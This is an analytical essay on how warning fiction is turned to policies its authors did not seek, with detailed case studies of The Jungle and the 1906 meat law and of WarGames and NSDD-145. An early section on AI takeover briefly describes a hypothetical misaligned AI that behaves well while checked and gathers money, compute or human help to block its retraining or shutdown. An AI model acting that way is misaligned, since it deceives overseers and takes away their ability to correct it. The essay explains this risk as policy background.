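# How Warning Fiction Gets Turned to Other Policies, and Whether AI Takeover Scenarios Will Be

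## What it means for a warning story to be misdirected

Some novels, films and written scenarios are warnings. They describe a bad future, or a bad present that looks likely to continue, and are meant to make people do something about it. Governments have occasionally responded to such works by adopting a policy the author never asked for. The standard example is *The Jungle* (1906), Upton Sinclair's novel about immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants, whose best-remembered result is a federal law on meat inspection. "I aimed at the public's heart," Sinclair wrote in *Cosmopolitan* magazine that October, "and by accident I hit it in the stomach." *Upton Sinclair*, from the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, reproduces a longer passage, in which he says he had wanted to frighten the country with what its industrial masters were doing to their victims, and had stumbled "entirely by chance"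 on what they were doing to the meat.

People who fear that artificial intelligence could escape human control have written warning stories, including *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025. Officials who read such a story might conclude that AI development should slow down, or that their own country should build advanced AI first. Distinguishing these outcomes from each other, and from policies that would have come anyway, requires a few definitions.

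*Warning fiction* is a novel, film or narrative scenario meant to make its audience avoid the future it shows. *The Jungle* fits this definition loosely, since the conditions it describes already existed. The *intended remedy* is what the author wanted done, as shown by the work itself and by statements made around its release. *Uptake* is the documented use of a work by officials in reaching, justifying or drafting a policy. Sales and public alarm don't count as uptake, however large, because the government may respond by doing nothing or by doing what it had already planned. *Misdirected uptake* is uptake that leads to a policy other than the intended remedy, or opposed to it. Such a policy can still be good, as meat inspection was, and may even be better than the intended remedy.

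### Partial, redirected and reversed uptake

Suppose a novelist writes about a chemical works that is slowly poisoning a town, and wants the works shut. If ministers read the book and order a filter for only the milder of two poisons, the uptake is *partial*, because they have addressed one harm and left the main one. If they instead remember a scene in which an ambulance gets stuck on a bad road, and rebuild the road, the uptake is *redirected*, because they have addressed a different problem. If they decide that a chemical this potent must never be left to foreign producers, and pay the works to double its output, the uptake is *reversed*, because they have used the book to support what its author opposed.

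A warning that officials ignored has not been misdirected. The works might double its output because demand rose, even though nobody in government had read the novel. The author gets the same unwelcome result, but the novel did not cause it. It is easy to mistake an ignored warning for a reversed one, because authors tend to warn against things that are already under way, and such things tend to continue. If an arms program grows after the release of a film against it, the growth alone does not show that the film contributed.

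Partial and redirected uptake are harder to tell apart, because the distinction depends on how broadly one describes the author's concern. A meat law dealt with part of Sinclair's concern if he was writing about everything wrong in the packing plants, but with something else if he was writing about wage labor. One therefore has to settle what the author asked for before looking at what the government did, or one will fit the description to the outcome.

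### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to a novel of 1906 and to a scenario about AI:

1. What did the author ask for at the time?
2. What shows that officials used the work?
3. What policy followed?
4. What would probably have happened without it?

If an official names the work in a hearing, a memorandum or the text of a bill, that is evidence that the work was used. A policy's resemblance to a popular film that came out shortly before it is weaker evidence, since both may have been responses to an existing worry. Even a citation doesn't show that the film changed anything. A legislator may quote a film to justify a bill that his staff had already drafted, which would still count as uptake because justifying a policy is a use. The policy's text, which specifies whom it protects, what it forbids and who enforces it, matters more than its reputation.

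Nobody can observe what would have happened without a work, so the usual method is to look for evidence that the same policy was already under way before publication. There is a good deal of such evidence for *The Jungle*. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hearts and Stomachs* (2020) dates the first federal meat inspection laws to the 1890s, and The Nation credits the novel with pushing public opinion in the direction it was already moving. A work may still have hastened a law or shaped its details without being necessary for it.

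The date of an author's testimony about their wishes matters a lot, because a writer who looks back knows how things turned out and may prefer one account of it to another. Sinclair made his remark about the heart and the stomach some eight months after the book came out, when Congress had already acted. Earlier letters, which DeGruson (1988) quotes in *Introduction to The Lost First Edition of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, support about half of it. In October 1904 Sinclair gave the publisher Macmillan an outline for a novel on "the breaking of human hearts" by a system that exploited labor for profit, so he did aim at the heart. But in September 1905, with Macmillan hesitating, he assured the firm's president that "the spoiled meat sensations" would help to make the book a success. Since he was already using rotten meat as a selling point, he did not hit the stomach entirely by accident.

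These letters undermine the idea that he was taken by surprise, since he expected disgust to sell copies. But that doesn't mean he wanted a food law, and nothing in the letters suggests that he asked Congress for inspectors.

Statements from the time also need some care, because they were written for particular audiences. In the same September letter, Sinclair offered to end the book at the death of the hero's wife and rework the rest as a sequel. That would have held back the closing chapters, where, according to The Wilson Quarterly, new characters discuss the socialist movement at length. Two months later, the arrangement with Macmillan had collapsed, and Sinclair told readers of a socialist weekly that the publisher's required changes would have ruined the book for its purpose. DeGruson prints both texts. Sinclair wrote to a commercial publisher about sensations and possible cuts, and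 to fellow socialists about the cause. The best evidence of an intended remedy is therefore the work itself, read alongside dated statements to more than one audience. A later interview is much weaker evidence. One novelist's correspondence can't establish how reliable authors' memories are in general, but it does show how far a famous recollection had drifted within about a year.

### AI takeover, racing and restraint

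An *AI takeover* would mean AI systems gaining control over human affairs against human wishes. It need not involve robots or hatred of people. The usual account of how it could happen starts with training, in which developers repeatedly adjust a system to produce more of the behavior they reward, rather than writing out its aims line by line. This may leave the system with aims that fit the rewarded behavior but differ from what the developers intended. A system with such aims is a *misaligned AI*.

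A weak misaligned system is a nuisance that its makers can retrain or switch off. The worry is about a system capable enough to work out that retraining would keep it from achieving its aims. Such a system might behave well while people were checking, and meanwhile acquire the money, computing power or human help it would need to stop them from retraining it or switching it off. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Misalignment is also distinct from takeover, since a system can be misaligned without ever taking over anything.

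*Racing* means developing AI faster, or with fewer precautions, to stay ahead of a rival company or country. *Restraint* means deliberately slowing, limiting or halting AI development, alone or by agreement. Anyone who fears both takeover and a rival is in a difficult position, because the rival may catch up while a developer checks a system for misaligned aims. If the rival reasons the same way, both cut their checks short, although both would be safer if neither did.

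Much of the trouble with takeover stories is that the arguments for racing and for restraint both rest on the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful. A reader who thinks the danger lies in the systems themselves will want every developer to slow down, while one who thinks it lies in who controls them first will want their own side to hurry. An author can hardly write a frightening takeover story without making AI look powerful, and either reader can use that to support their preferred policy.

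### Securitization

A takeover story may also persuade officials that AI belongs with the security agencies. Scholars of international relations use the word *securitization* for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the account they start from. A speaker with some authority declares that something endangers the survival of a "referent object", meaning a thing that must be protected. If an audience accepts the claim, measures that normal politics would not allow become possible.

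E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* uses France as an example. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists that threatened the whole world. He announced border controls and a state of emergency, and the security forces gained powers that would have been controversial in ordinary times. Scholars who call this securitization study how a danger comes to justify a particular kind of response, without denying that the attacks took place or that the group behind them was dangerous.

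According to the 1998 book, quoted in *'Securitization' revisited*, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such." A speaker who persuades nobody has made only a "securitizing move." The book is vague about how to tell whether an audience has accepted. One scholar proposed taking a change of policy as the sign, but policies change by degrees, and an issue may have several audiences. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair won Parliament's agreement to the invasion of Iraq without winning over the British public. This matters for warning fiction because a film mostly reaches the public, which, even if frightened, cannot authorize anything by itself.

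A novelist who writes a warning has a limited role in the policy that follows. E-IR classes the media, academics and think tanks as "functional actors," who help frame the story of a threat but lack the power to lift an issue above politics. Novelists seem to belong in this group. Officials have that power, and they can keep the novelist's threat while changing the thing to be protected or the measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) assigns the roles differently where the claim is that AI endangers all of humanity. Scientists are then the speakers, and national governments are the functional actors they try to engage. In both accounts, the novelist depends on officials for an actual policy.

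A warning can come to support a different policy when the thing to be protected changes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed twenty-five American texts on AI, including two that differ on what should be protected. In a 2023 statement about protecting humanity, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) of protecting the "free world," represented by the United States, with China as the leading threat. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied attempts to protect humanity as a whole in his dissertation on atomic energy, biological weapons and AI. According to the summary in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he concluded that these attempts fail when the great powers fear "the Other" more than they fear the common danger.

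Securitizing AI, which affects who makes decisions about it and under what rules, is still different from racing, which affects how quickly and carefully it is built. A state can put AI under security control to slow it, for instance by requiring a permit for every large training run and granting few. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that regards AI-assisted biological weapons as a national threat and makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, which makes other countries safer too. They add that states dismantled their biological weapons programs for national security reasons before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. This precedent may not apply to AI, because they also expect states to want AI for military advantage. In that case, security framing would draw more money into the race and discourage caution.

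Official language on AI varies accordingly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded passages by theme in documents including President Biden's 2023 executive order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Militarization made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while regulation made up 3.34% and 20.32%. These figures measure vocabulary, not actions. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), the Chinese state treats threats as challenges to social stability and national development and responds with comprehensive regulation.

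Racing can happen without securitization, as when two companies hurry to release a product. Some precautions do not need it either. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, a requirement that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to routine practice in the drug and aviation industries.

Officials reverse a takeover warning when they cite it to give a security agency control of AI so that their country can build the same systems first. The agency's involvement alone does not show that this has happened. If the author wanted AI development slowed and the agency slows it, the author has got at least part of the intended remedy, though perhaps from an unwelcome source.

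## The Jungle: a novel about workers that produced food law

*The Jungle* opens at a wedding party. Jurgis Rudkus, a Lithuanian laborer, has married his childhood sweetheart Ona. They and their relatives came to Chicago because one of them had a friend who got rich in the stockyards, and swindlers have already taken most of their money. Jurgis finds work on a killing floor, but his pay does not cover the rent, and soon all twelve people in the household, seven of them children, have to work. *The Jungle and Food Safety*, an article from the legal publisher HeinOnline, summarizes the rest of the plot. Ona's boss rapes her and blackmails her. Jurgis attacks him, goes to prison and loses his job. Ona dies in childbirth, their little boy drowns in a gutter, and Jurgis turns to crime until he happens to hear a socialist orator. The novel closes with a socialist speech ending "CHICAGO WILL BE OURS!"

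Sinclair openly wanted readers to become socialists. He approved an announcement in which Jack London, a fellow socialist, predicted that the book would make thousands of converts. Lawrence Reed reprints the announcement in *Upton Sinclair's 'The Jungle' Proved Regulation Was Required* (2014), a hostile, ironically titled essay for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a libertarian group. *What Life Means To Me* (Sinclair, 1906), the *Cosmopolitan* article that contains the line about the heart and the stomach, compares the proletarian writer to a man on a sinking ship, who thinks of getting himself and his comrades ashore rather than painting pictures in the cabin.

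Tainted meat takes up very little of the book. HeinOnline counts about six passages and Reed fewer than a dozen pages. In them, workers make "potted chicken" out of tripe, pork fat, beef suet and scraps of veal, and poisoned rats go into the grinders with the meat. Some of the filth comes from the way the packers treat their workers. Men with a bad cough spit on the floor because, in The Wilson Quarterly's summary, none of them can afford to miss a day. Sinclair meant such details as evidence against the employers, but a reader could just as easily take them as evidence that the meat was filthy.

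### From a socialist weekly to the statute book

The *Appeal to Reason*, a socialist newspaper with a quarter of a million subscribers, advanced Sinclair $500 for the novel and serialized it in 1905. The federal inquiries and the meat bill came only after Doubleday, Page & Co., a commercial publisher, published it as a book in February 1906 and gave free copies to newspapers. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) cites an estimate that more than a million people had read it by the end of that year.

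On March 10, 1906, Sinclair wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt in support of putting federal inspectors in the packinghouses and advised that they go disguised as workingmen, according to the National Archives' *Meat-packing House Inspections*. Roosevelt spent most of his March 15 letter to Sinclair attacking socialism, which he expected to starve the people it was supposed to help. He ended by promising that the "specific evils" in the book would, "if their existence be proved, and if I have power, be eradicated." He was willing to act on Sinclair's facts without accepting socialism as the remedy. Eight days later the publisher, Frank Doubleday, assured the president that the firm was asking Sinclair to cut what Roosevelt had called a "ridiculous socialistic rant" at the end, as the catalogue entry for Doubleday's letter to Theodore Roosevelt (1906) records, but the ending stayed in the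 book.

In his April 9 letter to Sinclair, Roosevelt gave a reason for concentrating on the meat. He had asked his investigator to look into the workers' treatment too, but wrote, "I have the power to deal with one and not with the other." As judges then read the Constitution, Congress could regulate goods that crossed state lines, while conditions inside a factory were mostly a matter for the states. Illinois, for example, had passed its own law on the working conditions of women and children in 1893. So the federal government could act more easily on the meat than on the workers' treatment, which mattered more to Sinclair.

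Roosevelt ordered two investigations. The Bureau of Animal Industry, the part of the Department of Agriculture that inspected meat, went first. Its preliminary findings led him to send two outsiders, Labor Commissioner Charles P. Neill and the former settlement worker James Bronson Reynolds. (The New Atlantis (2006) has these in the reverse order, but Roosevelt's own message to Congress settles the point.)

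Reynolds and Neill (1906), in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, reported only what they had verified themselves over two and a half weeks. They saw men shovel meat from dirty wooden floors into carts and climb onto the tables where others handled it. A freshly washed hog fell from its rail and slid partway into a men's privy, and two employees hung it up with the other carcasses without cleaning it. In one plant, the scraps waiting to become "potted ham" included pigskin and bits of rope. They had nothing yet to report on chemicals and dyes.

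A separate part of the report deals with the workers. Women and girls worked in rooms at 38°F, some standing in boxes of sawdust because the floor was wet. Girls of sixteen stood for ten hours a day. Physicians said that tuberculosis was unusually common in the yards, and Reynolds and Neill immediately added that its victims spat on floors from which others shoveled up scraps for food. They wrote that the national government would have to take on protecting the workers' health. But the laws they proposed covered inspection, labels and the sanitation of buildings, with nothing on hours, wages or injuries.

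Senator Albert Beveridge, an Indiana Republican, worked on an inspection bill in May without waiting for the report, and the Senate passed it that month as an amendment to the bill that funded the Department of Agriculture. Neill and Reynolds signed their report on June 2, and Roosevelt sent it to Congress on June 4 with a message urging the House to accept Beveridge's amendment. He threatened to take the government's inspection labels off canned meat if the House refused. The House ordered the report printed the day Roosevelt sent it, and that afternoon a newspaper in Albany, Georgia, ran the story on its front page under the headline *Drastic Inspection of Packing Houses* (1906). HeinOnline's article is wrong that the report was sealed from public view for many years.

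The packers' strongest allies in Congress sat on the House Committee on Agriculture. Its chairman, James Wadsworth of New York, and William Lorimer of Chicago worked with Swift & Co. and Morris & Co. on a substitute bill, according to Newman. At the hearings in June, Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. said that the packers had "no objection" to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them." He also complained that small uninspected firms never lost money on condemned animals. But the Oregonian (1906) reported that members of Congress with stakes in stock-raising hoped to leave the packers with the whole loss on infected stock.

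Roosevelt told Wadsworth on June 14 that almost every change in the substitute was for the worse. The Leavenworth Times (1906) printed the exchange, in which Wadsworth replied that the president was "very, very wrong." Late in June the Senate reluctantly gave way to the House. Roosevelt signed the meat inspection law and the Pure Food and Drug Act on June 30, 1906.

### What the meat law required, and who paid

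The Meat Inspection Act was a few pages of the Agriculture Department's annual funding law. It provided for inspecting animals before slaughter, carcasses afterwards, and the products packers made from them. It let the department set sanitary standards for plants that shipped meat across state lines or abroad, and prohibited adulteration and false labels. The act did not cover packers who sold only within one state.

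Some sources, including The Wilson Quarterly, date the law to 1907. But that is the year of another act, dated March 4, 1907, which superseded the inspection act of 1891, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The law now called the Federal Meat Inspection Act descends from the 1907 act.

Beveridge had wanted the packers to pay for inspection. Roosevelt agreed, and proposed a fee of at most eight cents on each slaughtered animal. He said that he would otherwise have preferred the government to pay, but that Congress could defeat the law at any time by voting too little money, and would be tempted to do so once the public lost interest. The packers won, and the section that survives as the U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations* provides $3,000,000 a year from the Treasury. Congress partly met Roosevelt's worry by making the appropriation permanent, so that inspection did not depend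 on a vote every year. A 1934 law replaced this with annual appropriations, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2023).

### What the novel added to each act

Congress was regulating food production about twenty years before *The Jungle* appeared, so the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center is wrong to credit the novel with moving Congress "for the first time to regulate food production." In 1886 Congress taxed and regulated margarine, largely to please dairy farmers. In 1890 and 1891 it set up federal meat inspection, after Germany and other European countries had banned American pork over trichinosis, a disease caused by worms in undercooked meat. The 1891 act required inspection for exports and made it voluntary for meat sold between the states. By the mid-1890s, according to Newman, federal inspectors covered 76 percent of the beef and 52 percent of the pork sold abroad or across state lines.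 Government inspectors also appear in the ninth chapter of Sinclair (1906), *The Jungle*, where they condemn tubercular steers and a physician finds out what happens to the carcasses.

In 1906, inspectors could check the animal at slaughter but had no authority over how the meat was processed afterward. A packer could take meat from an inspected steer, mix it with floor scrapings and sell it in a can whose label cited the act of Congress of March 3, 1891, and added "Quality guaranteed." Reynolds and Neill called the label "wholly unjustifiable." The new law extended inspection to processing and made it compulsory for meat sold in the home market. Sinclair's most disgusting passages are also about processing, specifically the making of sausage and potted meat. Because his book and the law match rather closely here, it is reasonable to credit him with much of the law's content as well as its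 timing. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, call the meat act the "direct result" of his exposé.

They give Sinclair less credit for the Pure Food and Drug Act, which covered the adulteration and labeling of foods and medicines generally. Senator Paddock of Nebraska had introduced a pure food bill in 1890. It passed the Senate in 1892 but failed in the House, where the makers of cottonseed oil, a cheap ingredient in adulterated lard, had enough allies to stop it. Later bills were held up by disputes between makers of two kinds of baking powder and between producers of straight and blended whiskey. Patent-medicine makers also opposed the bills because they feared the federal government would start examining their claims, and newspapers that depended on their advertising opposed regulation too.

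Law and Libecap credit journalism with changing this, and much of it had nothing to do with Sinclair. In the autumn of 1905 *Collier's* ran articles by Samuel Hopkins Adams on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and women's groups flooded Congress with petitions. Roosevelt endorsed a food law some weeks before *The Jungle* appeared as a book. The Senate voted on the bill on February 21, 1906. In Law and Libecap's data, 71 percent of the votes were in favor, compared with 32 percent in 1903 on whether to consider a similar bill. The book came out the same month as the 1906 vote, so it is unlikely to have moved many senators.

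The novel may have mattered more in the House. Christopher Klein, writing for the History channel's website, reports that after publication the White House received a hundred letters a day supporting food safety legislation, and that the novel's grisly details eventually broke the deadlock in Congress. But the pure food bill had a sixteen-year history and had already passed one chamber. The novel probably helped it become law in June rather than a year or two later. By contrast, Beveridge wrote his meat bill in response to the uproar over the book.

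Popular accounts often wrongly name the Pure Food and Drug Act, or the Food and Drug Administration, as Sinclair's legacy. In 1906 the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry enforced the act, and its chief, Harvey Wiley, had campaigned for such a law for years. The agency was not called the Food and Drug Administration until 1930, and a different bureau handled meat inspection.

### Whether the large packers wanted the law

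Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the large Chicago packers were "warm friends of regulation, especially when it primarily affected their innumerable small competitors." On this view, federal inspection gave the big firms a government seal of quality and burdened rivals who could less easily afford to comply. Reed goes further, writing that the major packers strongly endorsed the 1906 law and "only quibbled over who should pay for it."

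Sinclair had said something similar before either of them. In 1906 he wrote that the American people paid for federal inspection "for the benefit of the packers," because it certified meat for export and left the diseased meat for Americans.

The economist Gary Libecap is often cited in support of Kolko, but he was writing about the 1891 meat inspection act, not the 1906 law. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap 1991) stresses pressure from the packers' rivals. Local slaughterhouses were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and farmers feared the power of the large buyers. Libecap and Law later noted that the big packers also came to support the 1891 act because it helped them sell abroad. This history supports the view that commercial interests shaped meat inspection from the beginning, but it doesn't show that the packers engineered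 the 1906 law.

Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, shares Kolko's suspicion of the law but corrects him on this point. He finds no moment when the packers lobbied for a government-enforced cartel. They fought Beveridge's bill because it would have charged them for inspection, and they accepted the law after their allies had changed it. The hearings support this account. Wilson testified like someone seeking good terms on something he expected to happen anyway. Reed's phrase "only quibbled" understates a dispute over the entire cost of the system and omits Roosevelt's complaint that nearly all the changes were bad.

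The evidence that the packers gained is fairly good but not as strong as Newman makes it. The number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, and Armour & Co.'s profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth to over 9 percent. Small firms complained that they had to rebuild their plants, and that the department could refuse an inspector to a firm it considered too small, which forced that firm out of interstate trade. Some of the missing 623 therefore presumably kept selling within their own states rather than closing. The number of packers was also falling before the law, from 1,367 in 1889 to 1,080 in 1899. If the government's stamp was supposed to restore foreign trade, it did poorly, since Newman's own figures show meat exports falling from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914.

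Other historians reply that there was a real danger to health. According to Newman, John Braeman, James Harvey Young, Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode defend the view that Congress acted in the public interest. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*, describe bovine tuberculosis as a serious and growing threat to people and animals in 1900, and conclude that regulation in this case "arose from genuine health concerns." Their later book, *Arresting Contagion*, credits the Bureau of Animal Industry with eradicating devastating animal diseases. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call the book "unabashedly upbeat" about government regulation. Libecap, whom FEE quotes, had found no evidence of a major health issue with beef at the time of the 1891 act. His finding concerns people who ate beef around 1890, while Olmstead and Rhode's concerns a cattle disease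 that was spreading a decade later, through dairy herds among others, so the two conflict less than they appear to.

Neither settles what the Chicago plants were like in 1906. The Bureau of Animal Industry sent investigators, who accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact." They found no poisoned rats in the food and only one case of a man falling into a vat, and his fellow workers had recovered his body. Newman trusts this report because the bureau always wanted a larger budget and a scandal could have helped it get one. But the bureau also had a reputation to protect, because its inspectors had been working in those buildings for years. Wilson mostly explained what Neill and Reynolds saw rather than denying it. He said that the sight of blood had upset them and that wood made a better cutting surface than metal.

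The packers did not want this law until they had changed it, and then they benefited from it. This doesn't mean that the filth was imaginary or the inspection useless. Newman himself grants that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, though he thinks other means could have done the same.

### Sinclair's part in the redirection

Sinclair wrote the novel to win people to socialism, but by March 1906 he was recommending federal inspectors to the president. According to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site, he was "peppering" Roosevelt with letters and recommendations on regulation barely a week after publication. He helped put Neill on what Roosevelt considered the right track. On April 11, when the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the president had called off the inquiry because Sinclair had lied to him, Sinclair telephoned the White House to ask whether it was true, according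 to the entry for his telephone message (1906). Roosevelt wrote to him the same day, telling him to keep his head. In public, Sinclair defended the book's accuracy by citing court records in which Chicago packers had pleaded guilty to selling adulterated meat.

Sinclair had an obvious reason to defend the passages on meat. Critics were calling him a liar, and an investigator could find condemned meat, photograph it or look it up in a court file. No investigator could have established in two and a half weeks that socialism was necessary. But each time Sinclair defended those passages, he helped make meat the subject. The later image of him as a man who hit the public's stomach "by accident" leaves out the months he spent defending them.

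Sinclair did not get quite what he asked for, even on inspection. According to Reed, he opposed the final law as a boon to the big packers, and a textbook note on the novel gives the public funding as his reason. He seems to have wanted the packers to pay for inspectors who would catch their violations. By the definitions set out earlier, the uptake was partial. Officials addressed one harm the novel describes, by a means Sinclair had supported in a letter, but they did not address the larger harm he wrote the book to expose or adopt the remedy he wrote it to promote.

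### The packinghouse workers afterwards

Neither act of 1906 contained any significant protection for workers. Some workers probably gained indirectly, because the government could order clean floors and washbasins to keep the meat clean, and these also improved the workplace. But neither act entitled them to shorter hours, higher pay or compensation for injuries. HeinOnline places significant labor reform almost thirty years later, in the New Deal, when the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected the right to organize. Its account of that reform gives the novel no part.

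In a 1932 memoir, Sinclair called his reputation for cleaning up the yards "mostly delusion" and said nobody even pretended he had improved the workers' conditions. He had a motive to sound disappointed, since he was still a socialist and wanted more than inspection, but the text of both statutes supports his remark about the workers.

The political movement Sinclair wrote for did grow. By 1912 the Socialist Party had six times as many members as when he joined it in 1904, though The Wilson Quarterly attributes only part of this growth to the novel and also credits the appeal of Eugene Debs, the party's presidential candidate. Sinclair ran for Congress in New Jersey in 1906, at the height of his fame, and won 3 percent of the vote.

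### Why readers acted on the meat

A reader in Boston could feel sorry for Jurgis and still be safe from his troubles, but had probably eaten Chicago sausage that week. Self-interest is the common explanation for why the novel led to food law, and it seems right but incomplete. People put up with many risks to themselves when they think they can manage them, so self-interest alone would not have produced a law.

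Consumers could not manage this risk on their own. In a speech that Law and Libecap quote, a congressman of the 1880s observed that a buyer who gets a shoe with a paper sole will find out by wearing it and can shop elsewhere. But detecting adulterated food takes a chemist. A worried reader of *The Jungle* could not tell a good can from a bad one, and both carried the government's name. Roosevelt's message also pointed out that the law prohibited shipping uninspected meat to foreigners but allowed it for Americans, an insult that the Albany newspaper put in its headlines.

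Readers could also hurt the packers by not buying meat. HeinOnline reports that American sales of meat products fell by half within a year, while Reed gives that figure for foreign purchases, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The trade was certainly frightened. A speaker quoted in The Oregonian in June 1906 said that the price paid to beef producers had dropped by 73 to 91 cents per hundred pounds in a few weeks, and that no bill would reassure the public unless it satisfied the president. The packers therefore needed a law that customers would trust. Sympathy for the workers caused them no comparable loss, and the workers' own attempt at pressure, the stockyard strike of 1904, had failed.

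Finally, Congress could respond to fear of bad meat by enlarging an existing bureau, but it had no such ready-made measure for the workers. It is hard to say how much each of these factors influenced readers, because nobody surveyed them, and the letters to the White House and the fall in sales are indirect evidence of what they felt. But the eleven-page document that Neill and Reynolds put before Congress described the workers' cold rooms and ten-hour days as well as the dirty meat, and Congress legislated on the meat.

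## WarGames: a film about nuclear war that produced computer security rules

*WarGames* (1983), a Hollywood thriller directed by John Badham and written by Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, contains two warnings. The first is that a teenager with a home computer might get into a military one. The second is that a machine in charge of nuclear missiles might be unable to tell a game from a war. Over the next five years, the US government produced a presidential directive and three laws on computer crime and security, but nothing comparable on who or what should launch missiles.

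The film opens with two officers in an underground missile launch center receiving an order to fire. One takes his hand off his key while the other points a gun at him. The order was only a test. Mandel's *Is this a game, or is it real?* describes the next scene, in which many crews turn out to have failed to launch and a computer specialist proposes taking humans "out of the loop." Their job goes to the WOPR, a computer that simulates World War III around the clock and looks for ways to improve its score.

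David Lightman, a high school student looking for games, comes across this machine by having his modem dial one number after another. He guesses the password, turns down a game of chess and picks "Global Thermonuclear War." Officers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, mistake the simulated Soviet strike for a real one, and the computer comes close to launching real missiles in reply. When David asks whether this is a game or real, it answers, "What's the difference?" It gives up the war only after working out that nobody can win, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play," a line quoted in The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

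A break-in sets off the crisis in WarGames, but the computer can start a nuclear war only because officials had already put it in charge of the missiles. It is playing the game they built it to play, without malice toward anyone.

### What the filmmakers wanted to say

Lasker summed up the message about nuclear weapons as "don't get humans out of the loop" in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, which appeared by March 2020. He was recalling a drink that he and Parkes had with General James Hartinger, the head of NORAD, while researching the script. According to Lasker, Hartinger loved the idea and complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the loop to save time, although there had been false alarms.

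That recollection dates from roughly forty years later, when journalists were already crediting the film with computer security policy. But an earlier interview Badham gave to *American Film*, quoted in TCM's *War Games*, agrees with it. He said that the film was about technology taking over our lives, and that the danger grew as people delegated more authority to computers. The film also puts the launch-key scene before any hacker appears. Lasker speaks for Parkes as well as himself, and nothing suggests that Parkes disagreed.

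They were not campaigners in the way Sinclair was. Lasker got the idea of a brilliant, delinquent boy from a television documentary about Stephen Hawking, and the computers came later. Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames* gives Lasker's account that Parkes was losing faith in the plot when the television news reported a false nuclear alarm. Badham told an interviewer that he had liked the story of a frightened boy caught up in something too big for him (Rogers 2008, *How War Games Director John Badham Avoided WWIII in 1983*).

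Lasker and Badham did not ask in any of these statements for better security on military computers or for prison sentences for hackers. Their hero is a hacker, whom they based largely on David Scott Lewis, a real hacker who advised them. The scholar Douglas Thomas, whom Mandel cites, thinks the film presents the hacker as the right person to teach the new technology. Other critics think it shows that teenagers and computers both need adult supervision, which is closer to what Congress concluded.

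One man who worked on the film, the RAND Corporation computer scientist Willis Ware, did care about computer security. In 1967 he had written a paper warning that anyone with certain skills could break into a shared network and move around in it. When the writers asked him whether a boy could reach NORAD by telephone, he told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open.

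### Reagan's question

Lasker's parents had hosted the Reagans at dinner parties when he was a child, and he got the film to them by calling Nancy Reagan's office. The Reagans watched it at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembers silence at the end until Mrs. Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?"

On June 8 President Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. According to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), Reagan put down his index cards, told them the plot of *WarGames* and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him that the problem was "much worse than you think."

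Reagan's words "something like this" could refer to either warning. Kaplan's article next asks whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers, but does not include that question in the quotation. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), which draws on Kaplan's book, attributes the question to Reagan. Reagan may have been thinking of the missiles too, since the meeting was about nuclear arms and Weinberg wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that he worried about an accidental launch by either side.

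Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's senior official for communications and intelligence, who answered it with computers in mind. Latham had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. He knew that the NSA had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he expected others to do the same to American ones. An officer responsible for launch procedures might have focused on those instead.

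The account of the exchange between Reagan and Vessey comes from Kaplan, who used interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. MEL Magazine, New America and Sullivan, in *How Matthew Broderick Shaped U.S. Cybersecurity Policy*, all take it from him. Weinberg supports part of it, since he also says that Reagan raised the film with members of Congress. By 2008, Badham had heard a different version, in which Reagan brought up the film while people were explaining to him why his missile defense plan was so hard to build. Badham was repeating a story he found funny, and Kaplan is the better source.

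### The directive and the National Security Agency

Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies that ended fifteen months later in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), and that Latham was its main author. Surviving papers fit this timing but make the authorship less clear. In late summer 1983, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, nearly twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft.

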